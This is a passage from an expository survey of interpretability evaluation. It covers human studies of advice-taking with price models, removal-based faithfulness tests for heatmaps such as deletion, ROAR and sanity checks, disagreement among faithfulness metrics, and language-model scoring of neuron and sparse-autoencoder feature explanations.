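Deviation cannot distinguish a person who was persuaded by the model from one who already agreed with it. The third experiment therefore used weight of advice, a measure from research on how people take advice. If $u_1$ is a person's estimate before seeing the model's prediction and $u_2$ the estimate afterwards, then

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{|u_2 - u_1|}{|m - u_1|}$$

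Someone who first estimates $1.0 million, sees a prediction of $1.5 million and settles on $1.3 million has a weight of advice of 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. Ignoring the model gives 0 and adopting its price gives 1. The measure is undefined when the first estimate equals the prediction, so the researchers left those cases out. It also ignores direction, so a person who reacted to the same prediction by dropping to $0.7 million would also score 0.6.

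The first estimate has to be independent of the model. In a pilot, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked for an estimate, showed the model and its prediction, and asked for a revision before moving on to the next apartment. People with the clear two-input model soon gave first estimates close to predictions they had not yet seen, probably because they had learned the price per bathroom and were applying it themselves. That could be a real benefit of a clear model, but it makes weight of advice impossible to compare between groups. In the full experiment, the 1,000 participants estimated all twelve prices before they heard anything about a model.

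Average weight of advice ranged from 0.55 to 0.64 across the four versions. The preregistered comparison between the clear two-input model and the hidden eight-input one again showed no significant difference. A fifth group was told that the predictions came from a human expert and followed them about as closely as people followed the same predictions from a hidden model.

However, the preregistered comparison changes both the number of inputs and the visibility of the coefficients, so their effects can cancel out. The paper's appendix also compares both clear versions with both hidden ones. There, visible coefficients increased weight of advice in the third experiment (p = 0.001), but in the first they led people to stray further from the model on ordinary apartments (p = 0.016). These comparisons are weaker evidence because the researchers had not registered hypotheses about them, but they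 suggest that visible coefficients can affect how closely people follow a model, and that the direction may depend on the procedure.

The procedure also changed the results on the two unusual apartments. When people had estimated every price beforehand, those who saw the coefficients corrected the model's errors as well as everyone else did.

### Information overload as an explanation

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two reasons for the change. One is information overload, since people looking at a screen full of coefficients may not notice that an apartment has three bathrooms and one bedroom. The other is that estimating the price beforehand makes people look at the apartment itself.

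The other is anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to shift toward a number they have already seen. In the first two experiments, participants gave their own estimate while the screen still showed their guess at the model's prediction. People with the clear two-input model could work out its inflated price, so they had a high number in front of them. People with a hidden model tended to guess lower, apparently because they assumed it would allow for the odd layout. In the third experiment, the screen showed participants' own earlier estimate instead.

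The fourth experiment removed this anchor by no longer asking people to guess the model's prediction. All 800 participants had the two-input model, with coefficients either visible or hidden. Half also saw an "outlier focus" message, which warned them in red that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms and that they should take this into account. The test included the earlier invented apartment and a stranger one, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet, which the model valued at $1.14 million. This time the researchers used the signed difference $u_a - m$, which shows whether people's price estimates were below or above the model's.

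Without the warning, people again corrected both prices less when they could see the coefficients, so the effect does not require an anchor of that kind. People who got the warning corrected the prices more, and seeing the coefficients made no significant difference to how much they corrected them.

These results fit the overload explanation but don't rule out others. The warning both drew attention to the layout and told people to adjust for it, and such a strong instruction could remove a difference that had another cause. Two coefficients are also not much to take in. If the amount of information were the whole problem, people with the clear eight-input model should have done worse than people with the clear two-input model, but in the first experiment the two-input group ended up closest to the wrong price. Anchoring could explain that, but the experiment without the anchor did not include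 an eight-input model. Another possible explanation is that seeing the calculation makes a price look justified. The researchers did not record how people reasoned, and they recommend interviews and think-aloud studies.

### One manipulation, several verdicts

If three laboratories had run the first experiment with the same people and the same predictions, but each had used only one reasonable measure, they would have reached different conclusions. The laboratory that measured simulation error would have judged the clear two-input model the most interpretable. The one that measured deviation on ordinary apartments would have found it no better than the hidden eight-input model. The one that tested error correction might have advised designers to hide the coefficients.

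The result of a human study therefore applies only to the task the participants performed. Simulation error is a suitable measure for a bank whose credit officers have to tell applicants what the model will decide, but not for one whose officers have to catch applications the model wrongly refuses.

In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) showed 796 people on Mechanical Turk pairs of models that predicted Airbnb prices, with bar charts of how much each input mattered. Participants had to pick the model that would be more accurate. The number of inputs in the charts, which ranged from 1 to 19, had no detectable effect on how often people chose correctly. Dinu and colleagues conclude that simulatability may be a poor proxy for interpretability. As in the apartment experiments, fewer inputs did not help people judge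 a model. This doesn't contradict the simulation result in those experiments, since nobody in the Airbnb study had to predict a model's output.

The study also had a placebo group, whose bar charts were random. On one of the two versions of the data, this group still chose correctly 60.2% of the time, possibly because people picked whichever model had the smaller displayed error. On the same data, people shown explanations from SHAP, a popular method that divides a prediction among the inputs, chose correctly 69.5% of the time. This was only about 9 points above the placebo group, compared with almost 20 above chance.

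Dinu and colleagues found that the particular listing affected people's answers more than almost anything else they measured. This is a reason for caution about the apartment-price experiments, where the evidence on error correction comes from three apartments, all with too many bathrooms and two of them invented. People might do better with visible coefficients if the model's mistake were in the coefficients, such as a negative weight on something buyers plainly want. The participants were also laypeople in a single short session, and both models were linear.

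### Studies with professionals

Studies with professionals have used different designs, so none shows whether experts would make the same mistake. The closest in subject, *Expl(AI)ned* (Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz, 2023), had 153 people from the real-estate industry estimate listing prices for real German apartments. Participants worked alone, with a model's predictions, or with predictions and SHAP explanations. The explanations changed how people weighed the facts about an apartment and what they believed about prices in general, much as participants in the apartment pilot seem to have picked up the price of a bathroom. But people changed their beliefs selectively, in line with what they already thought, so misconceptions could survive. The study mainly examined how people reasoned, not whether they would catch a large error.

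Interpretability also led to worse decisions in a field experiment at a large fashion company. *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) compared two models that helped employees decide how many products to send to each store. When employees felt very uncertain, they accepted more recommendations from the uninterpretable model and performed better with it. From interviews with 14 people at the company, the researchers concluded that employees overruled the interpretable model because they overestimated how well they understood it. These employees apparently erred by following a clear model too little, unlike the apartment buyers, who followed one too closely. The company's two models performed about equally well, but they were different models, so the experiment isolates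 the effect of interpretability less well than one that changes only how a model is presented.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggested asking people for their own prediction before they see the model's. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tried this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in X-rays of dogs. An AI tool gave its verdict and confidence for each finding, without an explanation. Some radiologists saw these from the start, and others only after recording a provisional diagnosis. Those who diagnosed first agreed with the tool less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely changed their minds when its verdict differed from theirs. Diagnosing first protected them from some of the tool's errors but also led them to reject correct verdicts, and the tool was more accurate than the radiologists overall.

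## Removing inputs to test a heatmap

Unlike the apartment-price experiments, automatic tests need only computing time. The oldest of these tests remove the inputs that an explanation marks as important, because the model's output should change if the explanation is correct. Researchers mostly use them on heatmaps, which color each part of an image by how much it supposedly contributed to the output. The tests measure faithfulness, so a heatmap can do well even if nobody finds it useful.

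### Covering parts of a picture

Cheng, Nührenberg and colleagues (2018) designed the metric that Zhang and colleagues list under automatic assessment, in *Towards Dependability Metrics for Neural Networks*. It checks whether a network for self-driving cars recognizes a pedestrian from the pedestrian's own pixels or from the surrounding street. A small patch slides over the whole image, and at each position the program records the probability that the network gives to the original class. Positions where this probability falls below a chosen threshold count as hot. The score is the share of hot positions at which the patch covers part of the object.

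In Cheng and colleagues' illustration, nine positions are hot and five of them touch the pedestrian, so the score is 5/9. A companion metric divides the same five positions by all 30 that touch the pedestrian. A low value on this metric is good because it means the network can probably still detect a partly hidden pedestrian. On a real street scene, the network recognized a red car mostly from the car itself, but many of the hot positions for a person in front of the car lay outside the person.

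Cheng's metric measures the model, not an explanation of it. A network that recognizes cars by the road beneath them gets a low score, even though a heatmap that highlights the road is correct. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, used this example to argue against judging heatmaps by whether they highlight the object. They proposed two tests, deletion and insertion, that don't need an outline of the object.

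### Deletion and insertion

The deletion test removes pixels in order of importance, starting with those the heatmap ranks highest, and runs the model again after each step. If $h_i$ is the probability of the original class after $i$ of $n$ steps, the score is the area under the curve:

$$\text{deletion area} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{h_{i-1}+h_i}{2}$$

A small area means that the probability fell quickly, as it should if the heatmap is faithful. The insertion test starts from a blurred image and restores pixels in the same order, so a large area is better.

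The same arithmetic works for any model with a numerical output. An example is $f = 5a + 3b + c$, where all three inputs equal 1 and removing an input means setting it to 0.

| Order of removal | Output after each step | Area before dividing by 3 |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 9, 4, 1, 0 | 9.5 |
| c, b, a | 9, 8, 5, 0 | 17.5 |

The correct order gives the smaller area. The score depends only on the order, so rating the inputs 5, 3 and 1 gives the same score as rating them 100, 2 and 1.

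Petsiuk and colleagues used the tests to evaluate their own heatmap method, RISE, which blacks out random parts of an image thousands of times and gives each pixel the average probability of the class when that pixel is visible. On ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, RISE had a deletion area of 0.108 and an insertion area of 0.727, compared with 0.122 and 0.694 for LIME and 0.123 and 0.677 for Grad-CAM, which works backward from the class score to the network's last image-processing layer. But RISE probably has an advantage on the deletion test, because both work by setting pixels to zero.

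A researcher must also choose what replaces the missing pixels. Petsiuk and colleagues used a constant color for deletion and a blur for insertion. They blurred for insertion because an oval patch of pixels restored on a plain background has sharp edges, and the classifier may mistake it for a balloon. But blurring a small region removes too little for deletion, because a good classifier can infer the details from the surrounding pixels.

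### Retraining after removal

If a classifier trained on ordinary photographs loses accuracy when half the pixels in an image are replaced with gray, the missing pixels may have been important, or the classifier may be failing because it has never seen such an image. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured the second effect. A standard image classifier was right 76.68% of the time on ImageNet. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels in each image with the average color reduced its accuracy to 0.5%, but a new network trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information had therefore survived, and most of the original drop occurred because the first network had not learned to handle such images.

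ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", computes a heatmap for every training and test image, replaces the highest-ranked 10% of pixels with the average color, trains new networks from scratch and measures their accuracy. It repeats this for 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of pixels. The best heatmap method is the one whose top-ranked pixels lower accuracy most when removed.

Hooker and colleagues first tried this on artificial data with 16 inputs, only four of them informative, and ranked the inputs in the worst possible order, with the informative ones last. Without retraining, accuracy fell early, as it would with a good ranking, but with retraining it stayed level until they began removing the informative inputs.

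On photographs, three common methods (the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop) did no better than picking pixels at random, and usually did worse. The plain gradient measures how much the output would change if a pixel changed slightly. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank reference image to the real one. Guided Backprop discards negative values as it works backward through the network. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine heatmaps from many noisy copies of an image, did far better than random.

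Retraining solves the problem of strange images but changes what the test measures. Deletion measures how much one particular model relied on the removed pixels, while ROAR measures how much information about the correct answer remains in the data for a new model to learn. *GANMEX* (2020) also makes this distinction, treating ROAR as an indicator of how well a method finds the key features of a dataset.

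Suppose the bank's model uses only income, but the bank's records also include income tax paid. A faithful explanation puts all the importance on income. If the bank deletes income and retrains, the new model can use tax instead and be almost as accurate, so the correct explanation gets a poor score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained model is not the one being explained and that duplicate information can hide a drop in accuracy. They recommend testing the removal of different amounts of input, since accuracy should fall sharply once all the copies are gone.

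Heatmaps can also get good ROAR scores for the wrong reason. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred heatmaps before running the test. Blurring uses only the heatmap, so it cannot add information about the model, yet it improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. The shape of the removed area seems to explain the improvement. On photographs of birds, removing 90% of pixels scattered at random left a retrained network with 62% accuracy, while removing one random rectangle of the same size left it with 5%, even though neither choice of pixels depended on the model.

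This may partly explain why SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did so well, because Hooker and colleagues noticed that these methods tended to remove whole objects. The bias also affects a later test, ROAD. *Smaller is Better* (2025) describes ROAD as filling the gaps with noisy interpolated values and needing no retraining. Song and colleagues found that blurring helped in 78 of 81 comparisons using ROAD.

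### Randomizing the model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested heatmaps by changing the model instead of the image. If a heatmap reflects what a network has learned, it should change when that learning is destroyed. They replaced the network's weights with random values, layer by layer from the output down, and compared each new heatmap with the original.

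When the researchers randomized the model's weights, heatmaps from the plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed. Those from Guided Backprop and a combination of it with Grad-CAM stayed almost the same, even when every weight was random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that marks outlines in a picture without using a trained model. With Integrated Gradients, the result depended on how the researchers measured similarity. The outline of a bird was still visible after they had randomized several blocks of layers, but the correlation between the old and new values dropped to about zero almost immediately, because positive and negative values had become scrambled.

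In a related check, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorized more than 95% of them. This network had learned nothing general about what the labels mean, so its heatmaps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels. Guided Backprop still highlighted most of a handwritten digit for this network.

These results make one of Hooker's findings look odd. On a dataset of bird photographs, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad heatmaps built on Guided Backprop got the best ROAR scores. Adebayo and colleagues tested plain Guided Backprop on other images, so the two studies don't directly conflict. But a method that mostly traces outlines could do well on ROAR, since a bird's outline is useful to almost any model that has to identify it.

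Passing the randomization check does not show that a method works. A method that turned the network's weights into meaningless blotches would pass, because new weights would give new blotches. Failing is not conclusive either, because the result can depend on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. On these images, Guided Backprop highlighted the right object and passed the check, because its heatmaps clearly differed from those of a random network.

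### Choices that change the ranking

Researchers still regularly use removal tests. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), for example, recommends insertion and deletion or ROAR for checking heatmaps of tissue images. Recent work has focused on the fill, the value that replaces a removed input (many papers call it the baseline).

The choice of fill can change which order scores better, as the example with three inputs shows. Suppose removed inputs now take their average values instead of 0, and that a averages 0.9 while b and c average 0. Removing a lowers the output by only 0.5, compared with 3 for b and 1 for c. The order a, b, c now has an area of 20.75, which is worse than the 17.75 for b, c, a. Both fills are valid, but filling with 0 measures how much each input contributes in total, while filling with averages measures how much each input makes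 this case differ from a typical one.

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, prove a similar result for linear models in general. RISE, Integrated Gradients and other methods that use an input's value get the best deletion scores when removed inputs are filled with zeros. If random noise is added instead, the best scores go to the plain gradient, which depends only on the weights. The researchers also ran the deletion test on more than 15 heatmap methods for a standard image classifier, and the ranking changed substantially with the fill.

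The insertion ranking was much more stable, but Picard and colleagues don't find this reassuring. About 80% of the insertion score came from images unlike anything in the training data, so the test may mostly measure how quickly a method restores a recognizable picture. Realistic fills can fail to remove the information being tested. If a network recognizes huskies by the snow behind them, an image generator used to replace the snow will probably produce more snow.

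In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen compared four fills on breast MRI scans. Their network was a transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches, so they could also use attention masking to stop it from using a patch at all. The table gives deletion areas (lower is better) for three of the methods they tested and for a random order.

| Fill | Random order | Grad-CAM | Gradient Attention Rollout | HiResCAM |
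|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.346 | 0.358 |
| Darkest value in the scan | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.327 | 0.388 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.342 | 0.383 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 | 0.417 |

Poolpol and colleagues conclude that the ranking depends strongly on the fill. Their numbers support a weaker claim, since Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout are the top two with every fill and swap places by less than the margin of error. The fill had a larger effect on whether the methods beat random order. The black fill was far darker than anything in the scans and seems to have disrupted the network wherever it appeared, so anyone who used only that fill would have concluded that none of the methods worked. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) also found that common fills often fail to separate real heatmaps from random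 ones.

Rankings sometimes stay the same when the fill changes. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, trained a network called Ra-NEM to produce heatmaps that do well on insertion and deletion. Its score, the insertion area minus the deletion area, was 0.466 with zeros and 0.261 with blurring, but Ra-NEM ranked first, RISE second and Integrated Gradients third with zeros, blurring and noise. This comparison covers only three methods, and Ra-NEM was trained with all three fills. Møller and colleagues also report good results on other tests, including weight randomization, which is some evidence that Ra-NEM did not just learn to exploit the scoring.

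Sometimes the subject matter justifies a particular fill. In images of silicon wafers, zero already represents the background, so setting a spot to zero is a natural way to remove it. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) found that switching from zeros to blurring raised the deletion area for a transformer's heatmaps from 0.221 to 0.693. The paper concludes that the transformer's apparent advantage over other networks came partly from the fill, but still defends zero as the main choice for wafers.

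Ordinary photographs have no such obvious fill. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) uses the average color because black would match the reference image that Integrated Gradients normally uses. *Learn to Rank* (2026) averages its scores over black, average-color and blurred fills. Averaging makes the result depend less on one arbitrary choice, but readers also need the separate scores to see whether the ranking changes with the fill.

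There is less evidence about patch size. Poolpol and colleagues say it can affect results, but they did not vary it. The closest evidence is Song's comparison of scattered pixels with a single rectangle, where the shape of the removed area had a very large effect. Larger patches make the removed area more connected, so they could favor some methods over others.

### Whether the metrics agree

Two metrics can rank explanations differently even with the same fill, because they measure different things. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves this for three common metrics. Sufficiency measures how much the model's score drops when it is given only the inputs the explanation highlights, so a small drop is good. Comprehensiveness measures how much the score drops when those inputs are removed, so a large drop is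 good. Infidelity measures the squared difference between the change in output that an explanation predicts and the change that occurs.

Suppose a bank's model adds 0.6 to an applicant's score for proof of income, which can be either a payslip or a tax return, and 0.3 for a clean credit record. An applicant who supplies all three documents scores 0.9. One explanation of this score highlights the payslip, and another highlights the credit record.

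| Explanation | Score with only this input | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Score without this input | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payslip | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Credit record | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The payslip ranks higher on sufficiency because it contributes more by itself, but the credit record ranks higher on comprehensiveness. If the payslip is removed, the tax return can replace it, while no other input can replace the credit record.

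Shanklin and colleagues argue that neither result is a measurement error. The word "faithful" doesn't specify what an explanation should show about the model, so whoever runs the test has to choose, and justify the choice by the explanation's purpose. They apply this to American lenders, who must by law tell people the principal reasons for refusing them credit. The legal setting justified some of the choices in one bank's proposed procedure but didn't settle others. I find this argument convincing for sufficiency and comprehensiveness, which measure different things, but less convincing for a test whose result depends on an arbitrary shade of gray.

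Studies differ on how often metrics disagree in practice. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) summarizes earlier work by Tomsett and colleagues, who found that popular faithfulness metrics correlated weakly and that one metric's best method was often another's worst. *DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) found more agreement when comparing 13 explanation methods on models that read scanned documents. Several removal metrics, including sufficiency, agreed strongly on the ranking. The infidelity and monotonicity metrics did not correlate with any of the others, and *DocXEval* calls both unreliable.

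That conclusion about infidelity may not hold elsewhere. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) introduces a test that builds a predictor from the explanations and tries it on new data. It also compares the test with infidelity and with faithfulness correlation, a removal metric that did agree with the others in DocXEval. The test's rankings of four explanation methods correlated about as well with infidelity (0.43) as with faithfulness correlation (0.45), averaged over 1,040 combinations of dataset, model and data split.

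Removal metrics could also agree because they share a fault, the risk that Jacobs and Wallach warn about. The best method overall in DocXEval was Occlusion, which finds important inputs by replacing them and measuring how the output changes, much as the metrics do. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes a more worrying case in which Fake-CAM, a plainly incorrect kind of heatmap, can outscore leading methods on existing metrics.

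### Measures of how easy a model is to read

Tree depth, the number of inputs and Molnar's classification by type of model are also automatic measures, but they assess how easy a model is to read. Someone reading a small decision tree is reading the model itself, so there is no separate explanation that could be unfaithful. These proxies don't require an arbitrary choice like the fill, but like Slack's operation counts, they still have to be checked against experiments with people.

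Molnar's proposal is the crudest of them because it puts a linear model with three inputs in the same category as one with four hundred. Counting inputs separates those two models but ignores how the inputs combine, even though three inputs are easier to follow in a simple sum than when they interact.

Researchers use similar measures to compute how concentrated the importance is in a heatmap. In DocXEval, three such measures correlated moderately with each other (0.54 to 0.66), while a fourth had little or no correlation with them. Saifullah and colleagues also found that Integrated Gradients was one of the three strongest methods across all their tests, but it often spread importance over the whole document, which made its heatmaps hard to read.

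Shortening an explanation can make it easier to read but less complete. When a, b and c are all 1, $f = 5a + 3b + c$ equals 9. An explanation that lists only a is as short as possible and accounts for 5 of the 9 points. Adding b raises that to 8, and whether b is worth the extra reading time depends on what the reader needs the explanation for.

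## Language models that explain and score features

Sparse autoencoders have too many features for people to label by hand, so since 2023 researchers have used language models for most of this work. One model receives texts in which a feature is active and writes an explanation. Another receives the explanation and predicts where the feature will be active in other texts. The accuracy of these predictions is the auto-interpretability score. The procedure resembles Hase and Bansal's forward test, except that a language model replaces the student and predicts the activity of one part of a network instead of the network's output.

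### Simulating a neuron

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced this procedure for single neurons. They studied GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, and used the much larger GPT-4 to explain it. Each neuron went through four steps:

1. The researchers ran tens of thousands of short excerpts through GPT-2 XL and recorded the neuron's activation on every token.
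2. GPT-4 received excerpts in which the neuron was most active, with the activation beside each token, and wrote a short explanation.
3. GPT-4 then received only the explanation and some other excerpts, and predicted the activation on every token.
4. A program compared the predictions with the real activations.

The result of the comparison is the simulation score. If $a_i$ is the real activation on token $i$ and $\hat{a}_i$ the predicted one, with bars for averages over all the tokens in all the excerpts, the score is the Pearson correlation

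$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})(\hat{a}_i - \bar{\hat{a}})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (\hat{a}_i - \bar{\hat{a}})^2}}$$

The research group EleutherAI, which published its own version of the pipeline in July 2024, gives the example of a feature that is active on the word "stop", but only after "don't" or "won't". In the sentence "Please don't stop here because the bus stop is closed", with each word counted as one token, such a feature would have an activation of, say, 10 on the first "stop" and 0 on the other nine words. If the explanation is just "the word stop", the simulator predicts 10 for both occurrences of "stop" and 0 for the other words, and the correlation is 0.67. If the sentence contained only the first "stop", the same faulty explanation would score 1.

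The choice of excerpts matters a great deal because most neurons are rarely active, so random excerpts give the simulator little to predict. Bills and colleagues also scored explanations on "top-and-random" sets, which mix random excerpts with ones where the neuron is most active. EleutherAI objects that simulation favors recall (the share of active places that an explanation covers) over precision (the share of places it picks out that are active). Suppose a feature is active on "stop" only when it follows "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word stop" has perfect recall but poor precision, because it also covers every other use of the word. An explanation that mentions only "stop" after "don't" has perfect precision but misses the cases after "won't".

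In an announcement with the same title as the paper, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had explained all 307,200 neurons. Only about one in 300 had an explanation that scored 0.8 or more, and most of those neurons were not very interesting. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, sampled 400 neurons from the published data and found an average score of 0.16.

The low scores were partly due to GPT-4, whose explanations were worse than those people wrote, and partly due to the many neurons that respond to several unrelated things, which no short explanation could fit. Bills and colleagues also searched for directions in activation space that were easier to explain. They started from a random direction, had GPT-4 explain it, adjusted the direction to fit the explanation better, and repeated. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), a set of class notes on this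 work, reports that the resulting directions averaged 0.718 in a layer where neurons averaged 0.147. The search was designed to raise the score, which makes this result less impressive, whereas SAEs are trained without regard to whether anyone can explain their features.

A good simulation score does not show that the explanation captures what the neuron does for the model. Bills and colleagues had a more direct test, the ablation score, in which they replaced the neuron's real activations with the predicted ones and measured how far GPT-2's output probabilities moved:

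$$\text{ablation score} = 1 - \frac{\text{change in output with predicted activations}}{\text{change in output with the neuron fixed at its average}}$$

A score of 1 means the replacement made no difference to the output, and 0 means the predictions were no better than a constant. Calculating this score for every neuron would have taken too much compute, so they mostly used the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

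*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. It tests each of GPT-4's explanations as two separate claims. The first is that the neuron is active on all texts about some concept and on no others. The second is that the concept affects the model's behavior through that neuron. Even the explanations in which GPT-4 was most confident had high error rates on the first claim, and there was little or no support for the second.

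### Why cost changed the method

Simulation requires a prediction for every token, which is very expensive for an SAE. EleutherAI estimated that explaining and scoring 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost about $200,000 with earlier methods. Its own pipeline would cost $1,300 with Meta's Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The savings come mostly from asking easier questions. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version of EleutherAI's pipeline and compares the cost of four tests. Two of them, detection and fuzzing, require only yes-or-no answers about each text. The dollar figures are for 100,000 features, with 100 texts per feature.

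| Test | Input tokens per feature | Llama 3.1 70B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 17,000 | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | 19,600 | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, all tokens at once | 104,900 | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Simulation, token by token | 496,900 | $18,700 | $219,100 |

The cheaper form of simulation derives the predictions for a whole text from the probabilities the simulator assigns to the text's tokens. Companies that sell access to the strongest closed models don't reveal these probabilities, so researchers who want to use those models must pay for the slower form. Writing the explanations costs much less than simulation, at about $200 for a million features with Llama.

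Paulo and colleagues also argue that yes-or-no questions suit SAE features better than neurons. A feature is zero on almost every token, so knowing whether it is active provides most of the information in its activation. A neuron usually has some activation on every token, so an on-or-off prediction would lose more information.

Their pipeline first runs 10 million tokens of web text through the model and its SAE. The explainer, Llama 3.1 70B, then receives 40 passages of 32 tokens for each feature, with the active tokens marked and their activations listed. Features that are never active in the web text don't get an explanation. In an SAE with 131,000 features for Google's Gemma 2 9B, 15% of features were never active. With text closer to the SAE's training data, that fell to 1%.

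### Yes-or-no questions

In detection, a language model receives an explanation and several short texts, and predicts which texts activate the feature. In fuzzing, some tokens in each text are marked, and the model judges whether the explanation describes the marked tokens. One of Paulo's examples uses the explanation "Words related to American football positions, specifically the tight end position". For detection, a caption about "Patriots tight end Rob Gronkowski" should get a yes, and a sentence about the names of months in *The Lord of the Rings* should get a no. For fuzzing, the caption should get a yes if "tight end" is marked. A sentence about football coaches should get a no if the marked tokens are "about" and "men".

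These tests often contain more active texts than inactive ones, so researchers usually report balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on each group:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{active items judged correctly}}{\text{all active items}} + \frac{\text{inactive items judged correctly}}{\text{all inactive items}}\right)$$

On Neuronpedia, a public website of features and explanations, the stored fuzzing runs that Chen examined have 20 active and 5 inactive items. Suppose a scorer judges 18 of the 20 active items correctly but only 2 of the 5 inactive ones. Its plain accuracy is 20/25, or 0.80. A scorer that always answered "yes" would also get 0.80, without needing the explanation. Balanced accuracy gives the first scorer (0.90 + 0.40)/2 = 0.65 and the second (1 + 0)/2 = 0.50, which is the chance level.

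Balanced accuracy does not measure how often a scorer's picks would be right on ordinary text, where active passages are extremely rare. Suppose a feature is active in one passage in a thousand, and a scorer using its explanation correctly classifies 95% of active passages and 95% of inactive ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.95. Out of a million passages, the scorer would pick 950 of the 1,000 active ones and 49,950 inactive ones, so fewer than one in fifty of its picks would be right.

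The inactive texts are also usually too easy. If a feature is active on "stop" after "don't", a random passage will probably not contain "stop", so the scorer can reject it even when the explanation is wrong. EleutherAI proposed using texts that activate similar features instead. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) have a language model write the test texts. Some should activate the feature if the explanation is right, and others are near misses that should not. Their input score is the harmonic mean of the success rates on the two kinds of text, so a low rate on either kind reduces it more than it would reduce an ordinary average. If every matching text activates the feature but half of the near misses do too, the score is 0.67, while an ordinary average would be 0.75.

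Liu and colleagues use these results to revise the explanations. On 100 features, revision raised the input score from 82.1% to 91.4%. Their system makes up to ten further attempts and keeps the best, judged partly by the same score, so some of the gain may come from picking attempts that scored well by chance.

When EleutherAI first tried fuzzing, the scorer usually recognized correct marks but was very bad at rejecting incorrect ones, even though these were on randomly chosen tokens. Chen later found that simple rules can do very well on some fuzzing tests without using the explanation.

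### When the tests disagree

Detection and fuzzing can give very different scores to the same explanation. One feature in Gemma 2 is active on "is" in phrases such as "this is needed because". Llama explained the feature as verbs that link a subject to additional information, often in a formal or descriptive tone. This explanation scored 0.90 on fuzzing, because a marked "is" clearly fits it. It scored only 0.43 on detection, because the scorer had to guess which sentences contained the right kind of "is", and linking verbs appear almost everywhere.

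One explanation described another feature as web links with query parameters. It scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation, because a fuzzing scorer only had to notice whether the marks were on a link, while the simulator had to predict which parts of the link would be active. The explanation could help someone find texts that contain such links, but it doesn't specify which parts of a link the feature responds to.

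Paulo and colleagues found that fuzzing ranked 800 explanations in a fairly similar order to simulation (a correlation of 0.75), while detection's ranking was less similar (0.44). They also asked people to rate, on a four-point scale, how well explanations of 81 features fitted texts in which the features were active. The ratings correlated at 0.69 with fuzzing, 0.60 with simulation and 0.59 with detection. Two tests that take even less compute correlated much less with the ratings. One measures how much the explanation helps a language model predict those texts (0.34), and the other measures how similar the explanation is to the texts after a small model turns both into lists of numbers (0.32).

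These correlations are some evidence that the automatic tests track human judgment. But people rated how well the explanations fitted, and Hase and Bansal found no evidence that such ratings predict how much an explanation helps. Having people answer the same detection or fuzzing questions would allow a closer comparison.

### Explaining what a feature does

Detection, fuzzing and simulation all score explanations of which texts activate a feature, but some features are easier to describe by their effect on what the model writes next. Paulo and colleagues found one in Gemma 2 that makes the model produce words about reputation. It is active where such words are likely to follow, but the texts before them share no simple pattern, and the explanation of its inputs scored only 0.6 on detection.

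Intervention scoring tests explanations of this kind. The researchers change the feature's activation while the model writes, and compare the resulting text with what the model writes normally. A scorer then estimates how probable the explanation is, given each text. If $z$ is the explanation, the score is

$$S = \mathbb{E}\left[\log p(z \mid \text{text with the change})\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\log p(z \mid \text{normal text})\right]$$

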